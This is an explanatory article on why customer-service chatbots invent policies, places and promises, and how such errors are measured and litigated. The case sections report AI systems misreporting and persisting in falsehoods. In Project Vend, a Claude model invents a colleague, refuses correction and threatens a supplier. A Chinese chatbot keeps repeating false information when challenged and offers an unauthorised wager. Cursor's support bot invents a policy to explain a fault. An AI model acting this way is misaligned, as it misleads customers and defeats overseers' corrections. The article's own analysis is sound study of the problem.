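# Invented answers in customer-facing chatbots, and how far staff review and human feedback training reduce them

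## What a customer-facing chatbot is made of and what counts as an invented answer

A customer-facing chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language, usually on the company's website or in its app. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use them to answer questions about deliveries, refunds, bookings and opening hours. Some of their answers describe policies, places, events or people that do not exist.

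Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop types, "I wore my boots outside once and they pinch. Can I send them back?" The chatbot replies, "Yes! Our 45-day Comfort Guarantee covers worn footwear, so you'll get a full refund." The shop has no Comfort Guarantee, and its returns page allows customers to send back only unworn shoes, within 30 days. Real customers have received similar replies.

### The parts of the system

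Several parts contributed to that reply. A model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic built some of them, and the shop added the others.

The process starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a collection of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from the web. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels the statements in that collection true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the problem, warns that much of the text is fabricated, outdated or biased. The web is full of returns policies, so a pretrained model can produce a convincing one, but it may have learned nothing about the particular shop a customer is asking about.

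A pretrained model continues text. Supervised fine-tuning brings it closer to answering a customer by training it further to imitate example answers, often written by people. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, this training uses text in the form of conversations, in which the model plays only the assistant.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one a human rater would prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

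The shop then writes instructions that the model receives along with every conversation, such as a name, a tone, topics to avoid, and perhaps a rule or two about refunds. OpenAI calls these developer messages and gives a customer service chatbot for an e-commerce site as an example of a product that uses its models. Developer messages outrank the customer's messages when the two conflict, and OpenAI's own rules outrank both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls this ordering the chain of command. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* makes a similar distinction for Anthropic's Claude models, calling the businesses that build on the model "operators" and the people who talk to it "users". The shoe shop could well have included an instruction never to make up policies, but that instruction would not have given the model the shop's actual policy.

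Retrieval is meant to supply the policy. When a customer asks a question, software looks up passages in the company's documents and gives them to the model with the question. If the search had found the returns page, the model would have received the 30-day rule. The search may have found the page on shoe sizes instead, or the shop may never have set up retrieval.

The last component is the staff, who can review answers at two points. Approval before sending means that a person reads each draft, and may edit it, before the customer sees it. Monitoring after sending means that staff read a sample of the answers customers have already received. Staff may also take over conversations that the chatbot passes on. An employee approving drafts at the shoe shop could have removed the Comfort Guarantee if they knew the returns policy and were paying attention. Staff monitoring sent answers might have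 found it a week later if it was in their sample.

The model developer carries out RLHF, usually before the model has received any of the shop's documents. Staff review is done by the shop and does not change the model. A company that buys access to a finished model can choose among models, but it typically cannot retrain them.

### What counts as an invention

An invented answer, which researchers call a hallucination, is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the material the model received. The Comfort Guarantee is also an invented entity, meaning a policy, place, event, person or product that a model presents as real but that does not exist. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, includes a task in which models are asked about such entities, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. The bookstore does not exist, and the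 paper's sample of a bad reply includes praise for its unique collections of novels. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example that combines an invented animal, the "Parisian Tiger", with an invented event, its extinction by hunters in 1885.

Some people object to the term "hallucination". The research preprint behind OpenAI's article, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience. The rival term is "confabulation", which is arguably a better fit. Psychologists use it for people who fill gaps in memory with made-up details without intending to deceive anyone. Bang and colleagues use it in passing for the Storyhouse reply, as do Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, for made-up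 expansions of acronyms. Both groups still use "hallucination" as their main term.

Other faults can leave a customer with an equally wrong belief, but a company would repair them differently, so they are worth distinguishing.

An outdated answer was once true. If the shop offered 45 days until last spring and the chatbot still quotes that figure, it is repeating a rule that someone at the shop once wrote, and the fix is to update the documents. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023. Asked later about the most recent Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo when the right answer is Paris. They do not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with what the model learned. OpenAI's shorter definition, "plausible but false statements", seems to include it, so anyone comparing two published figures has to check which definition the researchers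 used.

Misreading a document is closer to inventing an answer. The model receives the right page but gets a detail wrong, writing "30 days from purchase" where the page has "30 days from delivery". Zhang and colleagues give the example of a summary that changes a friend's name from Hill to Lucas. Researchers usually count such errors as hallucinations, so published rates often include them. But the policy behind the answer exists, and a reviewer can find the error by comparing the answer with the page, whereas no page exists for the Comfort Guarantee.

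A lie requires intent. OpenAI describes lying by commission as making intentionally untrue statements, and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. Whether a model has beliefs or intentions in the full sense is contested, but it can invent an answer without them. A lie can also come from the company. In one example in the *Model Spec*, a business instructs its chatbot to deflect when users ask which model it runs on, and the business is responsible for a false answer of that kind.

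A customer can also talk the model into a promise by insisting, pleading or arguing that the rules must allow an exception. OpenAI lists a comparable case, in which a user sways the model's interpretation of a policy, as a violation of the chain of command. Such a promise may be just as false as the Comfort Guarantee, but the customer pushed for it and has some reason to doubt it, unlike the woman with the boots, who asked a plain question.

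Some statements can't be sorted this way because nobody can check them. If the chatbot adds that "many customers find these boots run small", the shop may have no data to confirm or refute it. Zhang and colleagues treat all unverifiable content as hallucination to have a workable standard, but acknowledge that others disagree, especially about statements that agree with common sense. The stricter rule seems sensible for a shop, since customers will assume such remarks are based on actual returns.

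### False to the text and false to the world

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness, meaning consistency with a given source, from factuality, meaning agreement with the real world. An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Bang and colleagues give an example in which a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text. They call this type intrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination, such as the Storyhouse reply, is one that the supplied text neither supports nor refutes and that has no basis in the training data.

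Answering from a company's documents is a closed-domain task, meaning the answer should contain only information present in the supplied text. A shop's written policy largely settles what its policy is, so faithfulness to the text and factuality mostly coincide. But if the document is wrong or out of date, a faithful chatbot will repeat the error. If retrieval supplies nothing relevant, an invented answer such as the Comfort Guarantee contradicts nothing in the text, so a check that looks only for contradictions will miss it.

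The choice of standard also determines what a test measures. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) groups existing tests by standard. It puts RAGTruth, in which people marked the unsupported words in answers based on retrieved passages, in one group and the *HalluLens* tasks in the other. A good score on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

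### Why customers rarely notice

The customer has almost no way to tell that the reply is false. It comes through the shop's own channel, where she would go to check a claim she had read elsewhere, and it has the same friendly, fluent tone as the true replies before it. It is also about something only the shop knows. She could easily look up a capital city, but if she finds no mention of the Comfort Guarantee on the returns page, she may conclude that the page is incomplete.

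OpenAI notes that users typically see only the messages meant for them and may not know that the developer's messages exist. The customer therefore cannot tell whether the model had the returns page when it wrote the reply.

Zhang and colleagues report that models now produce false statements that even specialists in medicine and law find hard to recognize. Asking again sometimes exposes an invented answer. When OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. But few customers ask the same question three times after getting a clear answer they like, and a model can also repeat the same error.

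### Abstention, calibration and the hallucination rate

The chatbot could have replied that it did not know the rule for worn shoes, or passed the question to a member of staff. Either response would count as abstention. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Comfort Guarantee falls in the last category.

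To abstain at the right moments, a chatbot needs some signal of how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Good calibration does not by itself prevent invented answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, would have no calibration error. A shop's customer would see the wrong answers, usually without a confidence figure.

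A hallucination rate is the share of answers that contain an invention, but it can be difficult to decide what to take the share of. The table below uses results OpenAI published for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Researchers generally count every wrong answer on tests like this as a hallucination.

| Out of 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
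| Right answers | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Hallucination rate, share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Hallucination rate, share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |

For o4-mini the two rates are nearly the same, because it answered almost every question. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the error rate among answered questions is double the rate among all questions. A company can use the rate among all questions to estimate how many customers will receive something false, but a customer deciding how far to trust an answer needs the rate among answered questions. Bang and colleagues report the latter as the "hallucination rate, when not refused", and *KGHaluBench* (2026) also excludes abstentions. The two rates can differ widely. In one *HalluLens* task, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 83% of the questions and got 48% of the rest wrong, which is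 about 8% of all questions.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses yet another denominator, dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer. On this test, Claude 4.5 Haiku has a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 at its high setting has 81%. Since their accuracy was 16% and 39%, Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49. Excluding partly correct answers, the share of given answers that were wrong was almost the same for both models, between 55% and 58%, so Haiku's advantage came from declining far more often.

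How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on its instructions. When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, it answered 20.8% of the questions wrongly and left 63.2% unanswered. When they added a note to each question saying that abstaining would earn no credit, the unanswered share fell to 1.5% and wrong answers rose to 76.7%. A shop that tells its chatbot always to be helpful and never to leave a customer without an answer may be doing something similar, so a rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

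Long answers need a finer measure because they can mix true and invented claims. FActScore splits an answer into separate factual claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports. Unlike with a hallucination rate, a higher score is better. A reply that scores 90% could still mislead a customer badly if the unsupported claim is about a refund.

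## Invented policies, places and promises that reached customers

The best-documented case is a false answer from Air Canada's website chatbot, because a tribunal heard the customer's complaint against the airline and published its findings. The other cases are known from news reports, forum posts and, in one instance, a developer's own write-up. Few of them are as simple as the Comfort Guarantee. One involves a published article rather than a chatbot, and another involves a festival that had drawn large crowds in earlier years.

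### A refund rule and a device limit

On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people traveling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel at once "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's reply, ruled out requests made after the trip.

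Moffatt relied on the reply and bought two full-price tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38 in Canadian dollars. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee said anything about applying later, so the call apparently did not expose the error. Moffatt applied for the reduced rate on November 17 and emailed the airline throughout the winter. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund, although it said it had offered a $200 coupon.

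A year later the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The tribunal made two addition errors of $10 each, both in Air Canada's favor. On its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.)

It is unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot used a language model. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the reply in advance, or the reply may have described an older policy. The case is better evidence about who is liable for a chatbot's false statements than about how language models fail, though people often cite it as an AI hallucination.

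In April 2025, some users of Anysphere's Cursor, a program that helps people write software, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them, who posted on Reddit as BrokenToasterOven, wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam". According to eWeek, the reply said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such rule, and Sam was a bot. Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025) adds that the user did not suspect this, and that other readers took the Reddit post as confirmation of a real change. The supposed change mattered because many programmers work on more than one machine.

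The bot, Sam, apparently gave the same made-up rule to multiple users, according to freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing*, a collection of such stories. That would have made the rule harder to spot as false, since customers who compared their emails would have found the same answer.

The error came to light because customers complained in public. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, replied on Reddit that there was no such policy and blamed a "front-line AI support bot". The logouts were real. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report in The Register, attributes them to a bug in how the software managed sessions, and eWeek traces them to a security update. Sam had given customers an invented reason for a fault that the company had not yet explained. A human agent might not have known the cause either, but could have asked an engineer.

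The company refunded the user and began labeling support replies written by AI. A label gives customers a reason to doubt an answer, which the name "Sam" did not, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate. None of the published accounts mentions anyone approving Sam's emails before they were sent.

Cursor's losses are hard to estimate. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes "a wave of cancellations" but cites only reports of users canceling, with no count. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had already reached $100 million in annual revenue, so even a few hundred lost subscriptions would have been a small loss. The damage to its reputation was probably greater, since its customers are programmers and the story spread on the forums they read.

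### A hot spring and a festival

In July 2025 the travel company Tasmania Tours published an article on its website recommending the Weldborough Hot Springs as a "peaceful escape". Weldborough, a former tin-mining village in northeast Tasmania, has no hot springs. The nearby Weld River is so cold that people searching it for sapphires and tin wear wetsuits, according to the owner of the local pub.

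This text was a published article rather than a chatbot's reply, so every reader saw the same false statement without having asked a question. It still belongs here because the company's AI-generated text described an invented place to potential customers, and because the company had a review procedure. The owner, Scott Hennessy, had outsourced the marketing to a firm that used AI. Ralphs (2026) reports in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* that Hennessy normally reviewed each post, but that this one appeared while he was out of the country. Saueurs (2026) adds in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* that the company published some posts by mistake during that time.

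Hennessy might well have caught the error. The article listed the seven best hot spring experiences in Tasmania. It included the real thermal springs at Hastings, but also Liawenee, which it described as the coldest place in Australia. Someone who sells tours of the island would have had reason to check that entry, but it seems that nobody reviewed the article. A procedure that depends on one person needs a way to hold posts back when that person is away.

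In September 2025, Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel, began getting a few calls about the springs. Later she was taking about five a day, and two or three people a day were turning up at the hotel. One group of 24 drivers from the mainland had made a detour. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported the story in January 2026, about six months after the article appeared. The visitors lost time and fuel. The company deleted the article and told CNN that the online abuse and the damage to its reputation had been "absolutely soul-destroying".

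Chatbots have also misled travelers directly. Saueurs retells two cases first reported by the BBC. In Peru, two tourists paid about €140 to reach a rural road on the way to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. A local guide overheard their plans and stopped them. In Japan, a couple used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike and got stuck on a mountain in the dark because it had given them the wrong hours for the ropeway. The wrong hours were arguably the more dangerous error, even though the ropeway, unlike the canyon, is real.

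The most recent case is also the hardest to classify. On the weekend of September 5 and 6, 2026, coaches full of visitors arrived in Jurilovca, a commune in Romania's Danube Delta, for the Festivalul Borșului Lipovenesc, a celebration of the local Lipovan community's sour fish soup, but there was no festival. Many visitors said they had checked with ChatGPT. *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI* (Sîrbu, 2026), a report for the public radio station in Constanța, describes how the town hall then asked ChatGPT itself and got the same answer, that the festival was taking place that weekend, on Friday, September 4, and Saturday, September 5.

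The festival had taken place in earlier years. Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026) dates the first one to 2009, when it was a local party for two hundred people. By 2023 the cooks were making 50,000 portions in 55 cauldrons. The commune suspended the festival in 2025 amid budget cuts, according to Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026), and did not organize one in 2026 either. ChatGPT confirmed an edition that did not exist and gave dates for it, so its answer falls between an outdated one and an invented one.

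ChatGPT may not have invented the dates. Travel agencies had been advertising trips to the festival since the start of the summer, with dates ranging from the end of August to the middle of September. None of them had contacted the town hall. When the commune asked them to withdraw the offers, some apologized, some dropped the trips without comment, and a few insisted that the festival was on, citing the internet. Népszava suggests that the agencies' advertisements probably misled the AI. The mayor's account does not show whether ChatGPT had searched the web. If it had, and had found the advertisements, it was repeating the agencies' error, and a tourist who used it to check an agency's offer was getting the same claim back.

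It is also uncertain whether anything on the web contradicted the advertisements. Sîrbu and Adevărul both write that the authorities had announced there would be no festival. But in the post they both quote, the mayor, Eugen Ion, wrote that the commune had not announced a festival and therefore there was none. People who know the village can infer that from the lack of an announcement. A chatbot that finds five advertisements and no cancellation notice has much less basis for doing so, though it could still have said that it found no official announcement.

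Reports differ on how many people came. Sîrbu writes of hundreds, while Europa FM's *Inteligența artificială a adus mii de oameni la Festivalul Borșului de Pește* (2026) reports thousands. Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) reports 10 to 15 coaches, which suggests several hundred people, plus an unknown number who came by car. Visitors bore most of the cost, since some had bought travel packages for a festival that did not happen. Digi24 reports that visitors stayed in Jurilovca anyway.

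### A colleague, a payment account and a wager

Anthropic has reported that its own model gave customers invented information. In Project Vend, in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, most of them Anthropic employees, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time the model told them to send their money to an account that did not exist.

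On March 31 the model described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no one by that name worked. When an employee pointed this out, the model did not withdraw the claim, and it threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The stakes were low because this was an office shop whose customers knew they were part of an experiment. The false payment account is still worrying, because a customer who follows a chatbot's payment instructions has no policy page to check them against. Nobody had to approve the model's messages before they reached customers, so the employee who knew that Sarah did not exist could correct the model only after it had made the claim, and the correction did not work.

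*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a similar case in China. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang was looking up a university for his sibling's college application when a chatbot gave him false information about a campus. It kept repeating the information when he objected, then offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there but asked for only about a tenth of that sum.

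Accounts of the original error differ. Li writes that the chatbot gave the wrong location for a main campus, which would be an error about a real place. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based English-language news site, writes that the chatbot invented a campus. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG describes an incorrect campus address, which is closer to Li's version.

The chatbot invented the promise; nobody at the company had decided to offer a wager. It made the offer after Liang told it that it was wrong, not because he had coaxed it, as some customers coax chatbots into discounts. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* records that the chatbot kept affirming the disputed information despite his efforts to correct it. He found the error himself during the conversation, and no member of staff seems to have been involved until he sued. The court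 dismissed his claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed.

### Why Air Canada paid and the Chinese developer did not

Moffatt and Liang each sued over a chatbot's false statement, and the two courts applied similar tests. Under both tests, a false statement alone was not enough to make the company pay.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Moffatt's claim of negligent misrepresentation met all five requirements: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it was negligent in making the statement, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that reliance caused a loss. The duty came from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable because Moffatt had no way to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The loss was the difference between what Moffatt had paid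 and what the bereavement fares would have cost.

Air Canada defended itself poorly. It argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that the right answer was elsewhere on its site, but could not explain why customers should check one of its pages against another. It did not supply the tariff terms it relied on, or a description of its chatbot that might have shown what care it had taken. A better-prepared company might have supplied both, so the decision is weaker support than it first appears for the idea that a company must honor whatever its chatbot tells customers.

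Liang had to meet a similar standard. In China, as in many countries, someone harmed by a defective product generally does not have to prove the maker was at fault. According to the CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*, the Hangzhou court instead treated the chatbot's output as a service, so Liang had to show both fault and concrete damage. MLex's *China court weighs liability in first generative AI 'hallucination' dispute* (2026) reports that the court found no fault by the company. Under such a test, a developer can defend itself by pointing to the warnings it gave users and its efforts to make answers more accurate. The Moffatt decision mentions no warning from Air Canada.

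Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* also gives Liang's lack of demonstrable harm as one of the court's reasons. He had produced evidence against the chatbot's claim before the conversation ended, so it is hard to see what he lost by believing it. Moffatt, by contrast, had two receipts and a screenshot to support his case.

In Liang's case, the court held that an AI has no legal standing of its own and that the company had not authorized it to make binding promises, which meant that nobody had made the promise of 100,000 yuan. The Canadian tribunal also refused to treat a chatbot as a separate legal person, but it held Air Canada responsible for what the chatbot told Moffatt because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The two results are easier to reconcile given that Moffatt did not win on a promise either. The tribunal awarded damages for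 a misleading statement, and the amount happened to be roughly the refund due under the rule the chatbot had given.

The most important difference for a business is probably whether the chatbot was describing the company's own affairs. Air Canada was telling its own customer about its own fares, which it knew and could have checked. The Chinese developer ran a general chatbot that answered a question about somebody else's campus. The shoe shop is in Air Canada's position. The Hangzhou ruling might be of limited help to a Chinese retailer whose chatbot misstated the retailer's returns policy, since a court could reasonably expect the retailer to know that policy. Neither ruling settles the matter, because both were first-instance decisions over small sums and don't bind other courts.

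AI companies do not always win under the fault test. eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case puts spotlight on fake online reviews* (2026) describes a case over a tool that generated fake recommendation posts for social media. The court found that two companies had failed to take reasonable care, in both how the tool worked and what it was for, and ordered them to pay 100,000 yuan. An industry analyst quoted in the article saw the posts' deliberate falsity as the core of the case, whereas nobody alleged that Liang's developer intended its chatbot to give wrong information about a campus.

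### What incident collections leave out

Two public collections record many cases like these. The AI Incident Database relies on submitted reports and human editors, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically gathers and classifies news stories. Both are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but not how often chatbots invent answers, since measuring that would require knowing how many answers customers received and checking a fair sample of them.

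Collections of these cases include only errors that somebody noticed and publicized. In the Air Canada, Cursor and Weldborough cases, people outside the company did both. Moffatt pursued a few hundred dollars for more than a year, when many customers would have given up. Cursor's users were programmers who already discussed the product on public forums. The invented hot springs at Weldborough made a funny story. A customer who pays full price because a chatbot wrongly told her that she did not qualify for a discount will probably never learn of the mistake, and no journalist will hear of it.

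Suppose a retailer's chatbot gives a million answers a year and one in a thousand contains an invented policy. It would mislead a thousand customers, quite possibly without any news stories. Another retailer's chatbot might invent a policy once, tell it to someone with a large following, and end up in both collections. Ranking the two by recorded incidents would wrongly make the second chatbot look worse.

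The entries also have faults. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* (2026) covers the Weldborough article and lists a single news report, although at least three outlets covered the story. It dates the incident to January 21, 2026, the date of the earliest known report, and mentions July 2025 only in a note, so anyone using the date field to count incidents by year would put this one in the wrong year. The database's entry on Cursor, *Incident 1039*, says the invented policy "reportedly" led to cancellations, a qualifier that could easily be dropped when incidents are copied into a spreadsheet.

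The OECD's entry on Jurilovca, *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*, has a larger gap because its summary omits the travel agencies, which had been selling trips since the start of the summer. According to the summary, thousands of tourists traveled after "ChatGPT and other AI systems" falsely confirmed the festival, so a reader would conclude that AI alone had caused the trouble. Software wrote both the summary and the explanation of why the event counts as an incident.

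In Ralphs's report, Anne Hardy, an adjunct professor of tourism at Southern Cross University in Australia, cites research suggesting that 90 percent of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. An itinerary may contain dozens of facts, and a wrong opening time counts as much as an imaginary hot spring. Even if the figure is correct, it is a poor guide to how often a shop's chatbot invents a returns policy.

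## Why language models state facts they do not have

A language model trained only on true documents can still invent a returns policy. In a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining pushes a model toward false statements even when the data contain no errors, because a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones on some subject will also write false ones.

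### Any model can sort true statements from false ones

In a thought experiment, the task is to sort a stack of cards with statements about people's birthdays into true and false. Half the statements are true and come from the same source as the training data. The other half are picked at random from all the plausible false statements.

A language model can do this because it gives every text a probability. Kalai and colleagues use a simple rule. If there are E plausible false statements, the sorter accepts a card when the model gives its text a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. The misclassification rate is the share of cards that end up in the wrong pile. Their Theorem 1 connects this rate to what the model writes:

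rate of false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The left side is the probability that a text the model generates is false. V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of false ones, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday, V/E is 1/364, because one date is right and the other 364 are wrong.

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a limited sense. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total frequency in the source of the training data. Pretraining tends to close this gap. If the model gave those statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training makes improvements of that kind. A small δ is a weaker condition than the weather forecaster's calibration, which has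 to hold at every level of confidence.

The proof treats the sorter's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting a false statement. The model gives any false statement the sorter accepts a probability above 1/E. Half the cards in the stack are false, spread evenly over E statements, so each false statement turns up with a probability of 1/(2E). The model therefore writes the accepted falsehoods at least twice as often as they cause sorting mistakes.

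The second mistake is rejecting a true statement. True statements make up half the stack, so twice the rate of this mistake equals the share of the training source that lies at or below the threshold. The model must give that region the same share to within δ. True statements can account for only a little of the model's share, since there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so false statements account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

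A small example shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every card. Half the cards are true, so it misclassifies 50% of them. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then puts the rate of false output at 99.7% or more, and a random guess among 365 dates is in fact wrong 99.7% of the time.

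### What facts seen only once reveal

Theorem 1 is hard to apply directly because nobody knows how often a large model would misclassify statements as true or false. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues replace this misclassification rate with the singleton rate, which can be counted. It is the share of training statements that are the only ones to answer their question. For example, a birthday that appears only once in the training data, in an obituary, is a singleton.

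The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20 of the last 100 questions in a shop's log came up only once, about a fifth of future questions will probably be new. A model can memorize a fact it has seen once, so such facts need not cause errors, but they indicate how many similar facts the model has never seen.

Theorem 3 covers questions that each have one right answer, drawn at random from a set of options, with "I don't know" also counting as valid. With a probability of at least 99%,

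rate of false output ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements, and E is now the smallest number of wrong options for any question. The third term allows for chance in which statements the training data happened to include. The table works through the bound for a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong options.

| Training statements (N) | Singleton rate | 2/E | Sampling term | Lower bound, before subtracting δ |
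|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 90.3% | none |
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |

At a singleton rate of 20%, a well-calibrated model trained on 100 million statements must be wrong at least 18% of the time. The bound becomes positive only at roughly 330,000 statements. With 10,000, the sampling term alone is far larger than the singleton rate, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear once, leaves out these corrections. That is reasonable for pretraining collections of trillions of tokens but not for a small data set.

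Nothing in the training data bears on the answer to an unseen question, so the proof can treat the right answer as if it were drawn by lot after training. Kalai and colleagues show that any sorter is then wrong about the unseen questions half the time on average. Doubling the sorter's error rate, as in Theorem 1, gives an error rate close to the share of questions that are unseen.

They also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is almost as low as the bound allows. It memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the options for the rest. In the 100-million case, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the theorem's bound could be raised only slightly.

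This model sometimes answers "I don't know", but at the wrong moments. On an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training source does for that question, which may be rarely. The people who wrote the training text may have had information that the model lacks, so adding more admissions of ignorance to the data doesn't solve the problem by itself.

For a shop's returns policy, the result depends on which detail the model has to fill in. If there were only five plausible return periods, four of them wrong, the term 2/E would be 50%, which would reduce the bound in the table to zero or below. Many shops also choose 30 days, so a guess of 30 would often be right. The name and terms of a special guarantee have far more possible values, and other shops' policies would be little help in guessing them.

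### Capitals, obscure places and citations

Most country capitals appear in the training data many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and Theorem 3 gives no useful lower bound on errors. This doesn't guarantee that models will get capitals right, but in practice they rarely get them wrong, probably because the data repeats them so often. A model has much less to learn from when a village appears in only one set of council minutes.

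Frequent facts can also crowd out rare ones. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training data in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model may link "shoes are" with "red" and ignore the brand. It will then give the wrong color for Brand B, even though the right one was in its training data. The same thing may have happened with Weldborough, if the AI had seen many travel articles that recommended hot springs and few that described the village.

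Liu and colleagues found signs that, in many cases, small pretrained models have some trace of a fact but rank a false answer above it. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, Qwen3-4B answered correctly only 13% of the time. When they had the model produce several likely answers to each question, the right one was among them 32% of the time. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 24% and 49%.

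Rarity explains invented citations less easily. Authors publicize their work, so a typical article is listed on personal pages, in CVs and in other articles' references, and few titles should appear only once in the training data. Yet language models are well known for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor internal representation may be a second cause. A database stores each title as a separate record and returns it exactly, whereas a neural network stores titles less reliably. They do not test this explanation on citations.

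A poor representation of language can force a model to make errors. This has been proved for the trigram model, a much older kind that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

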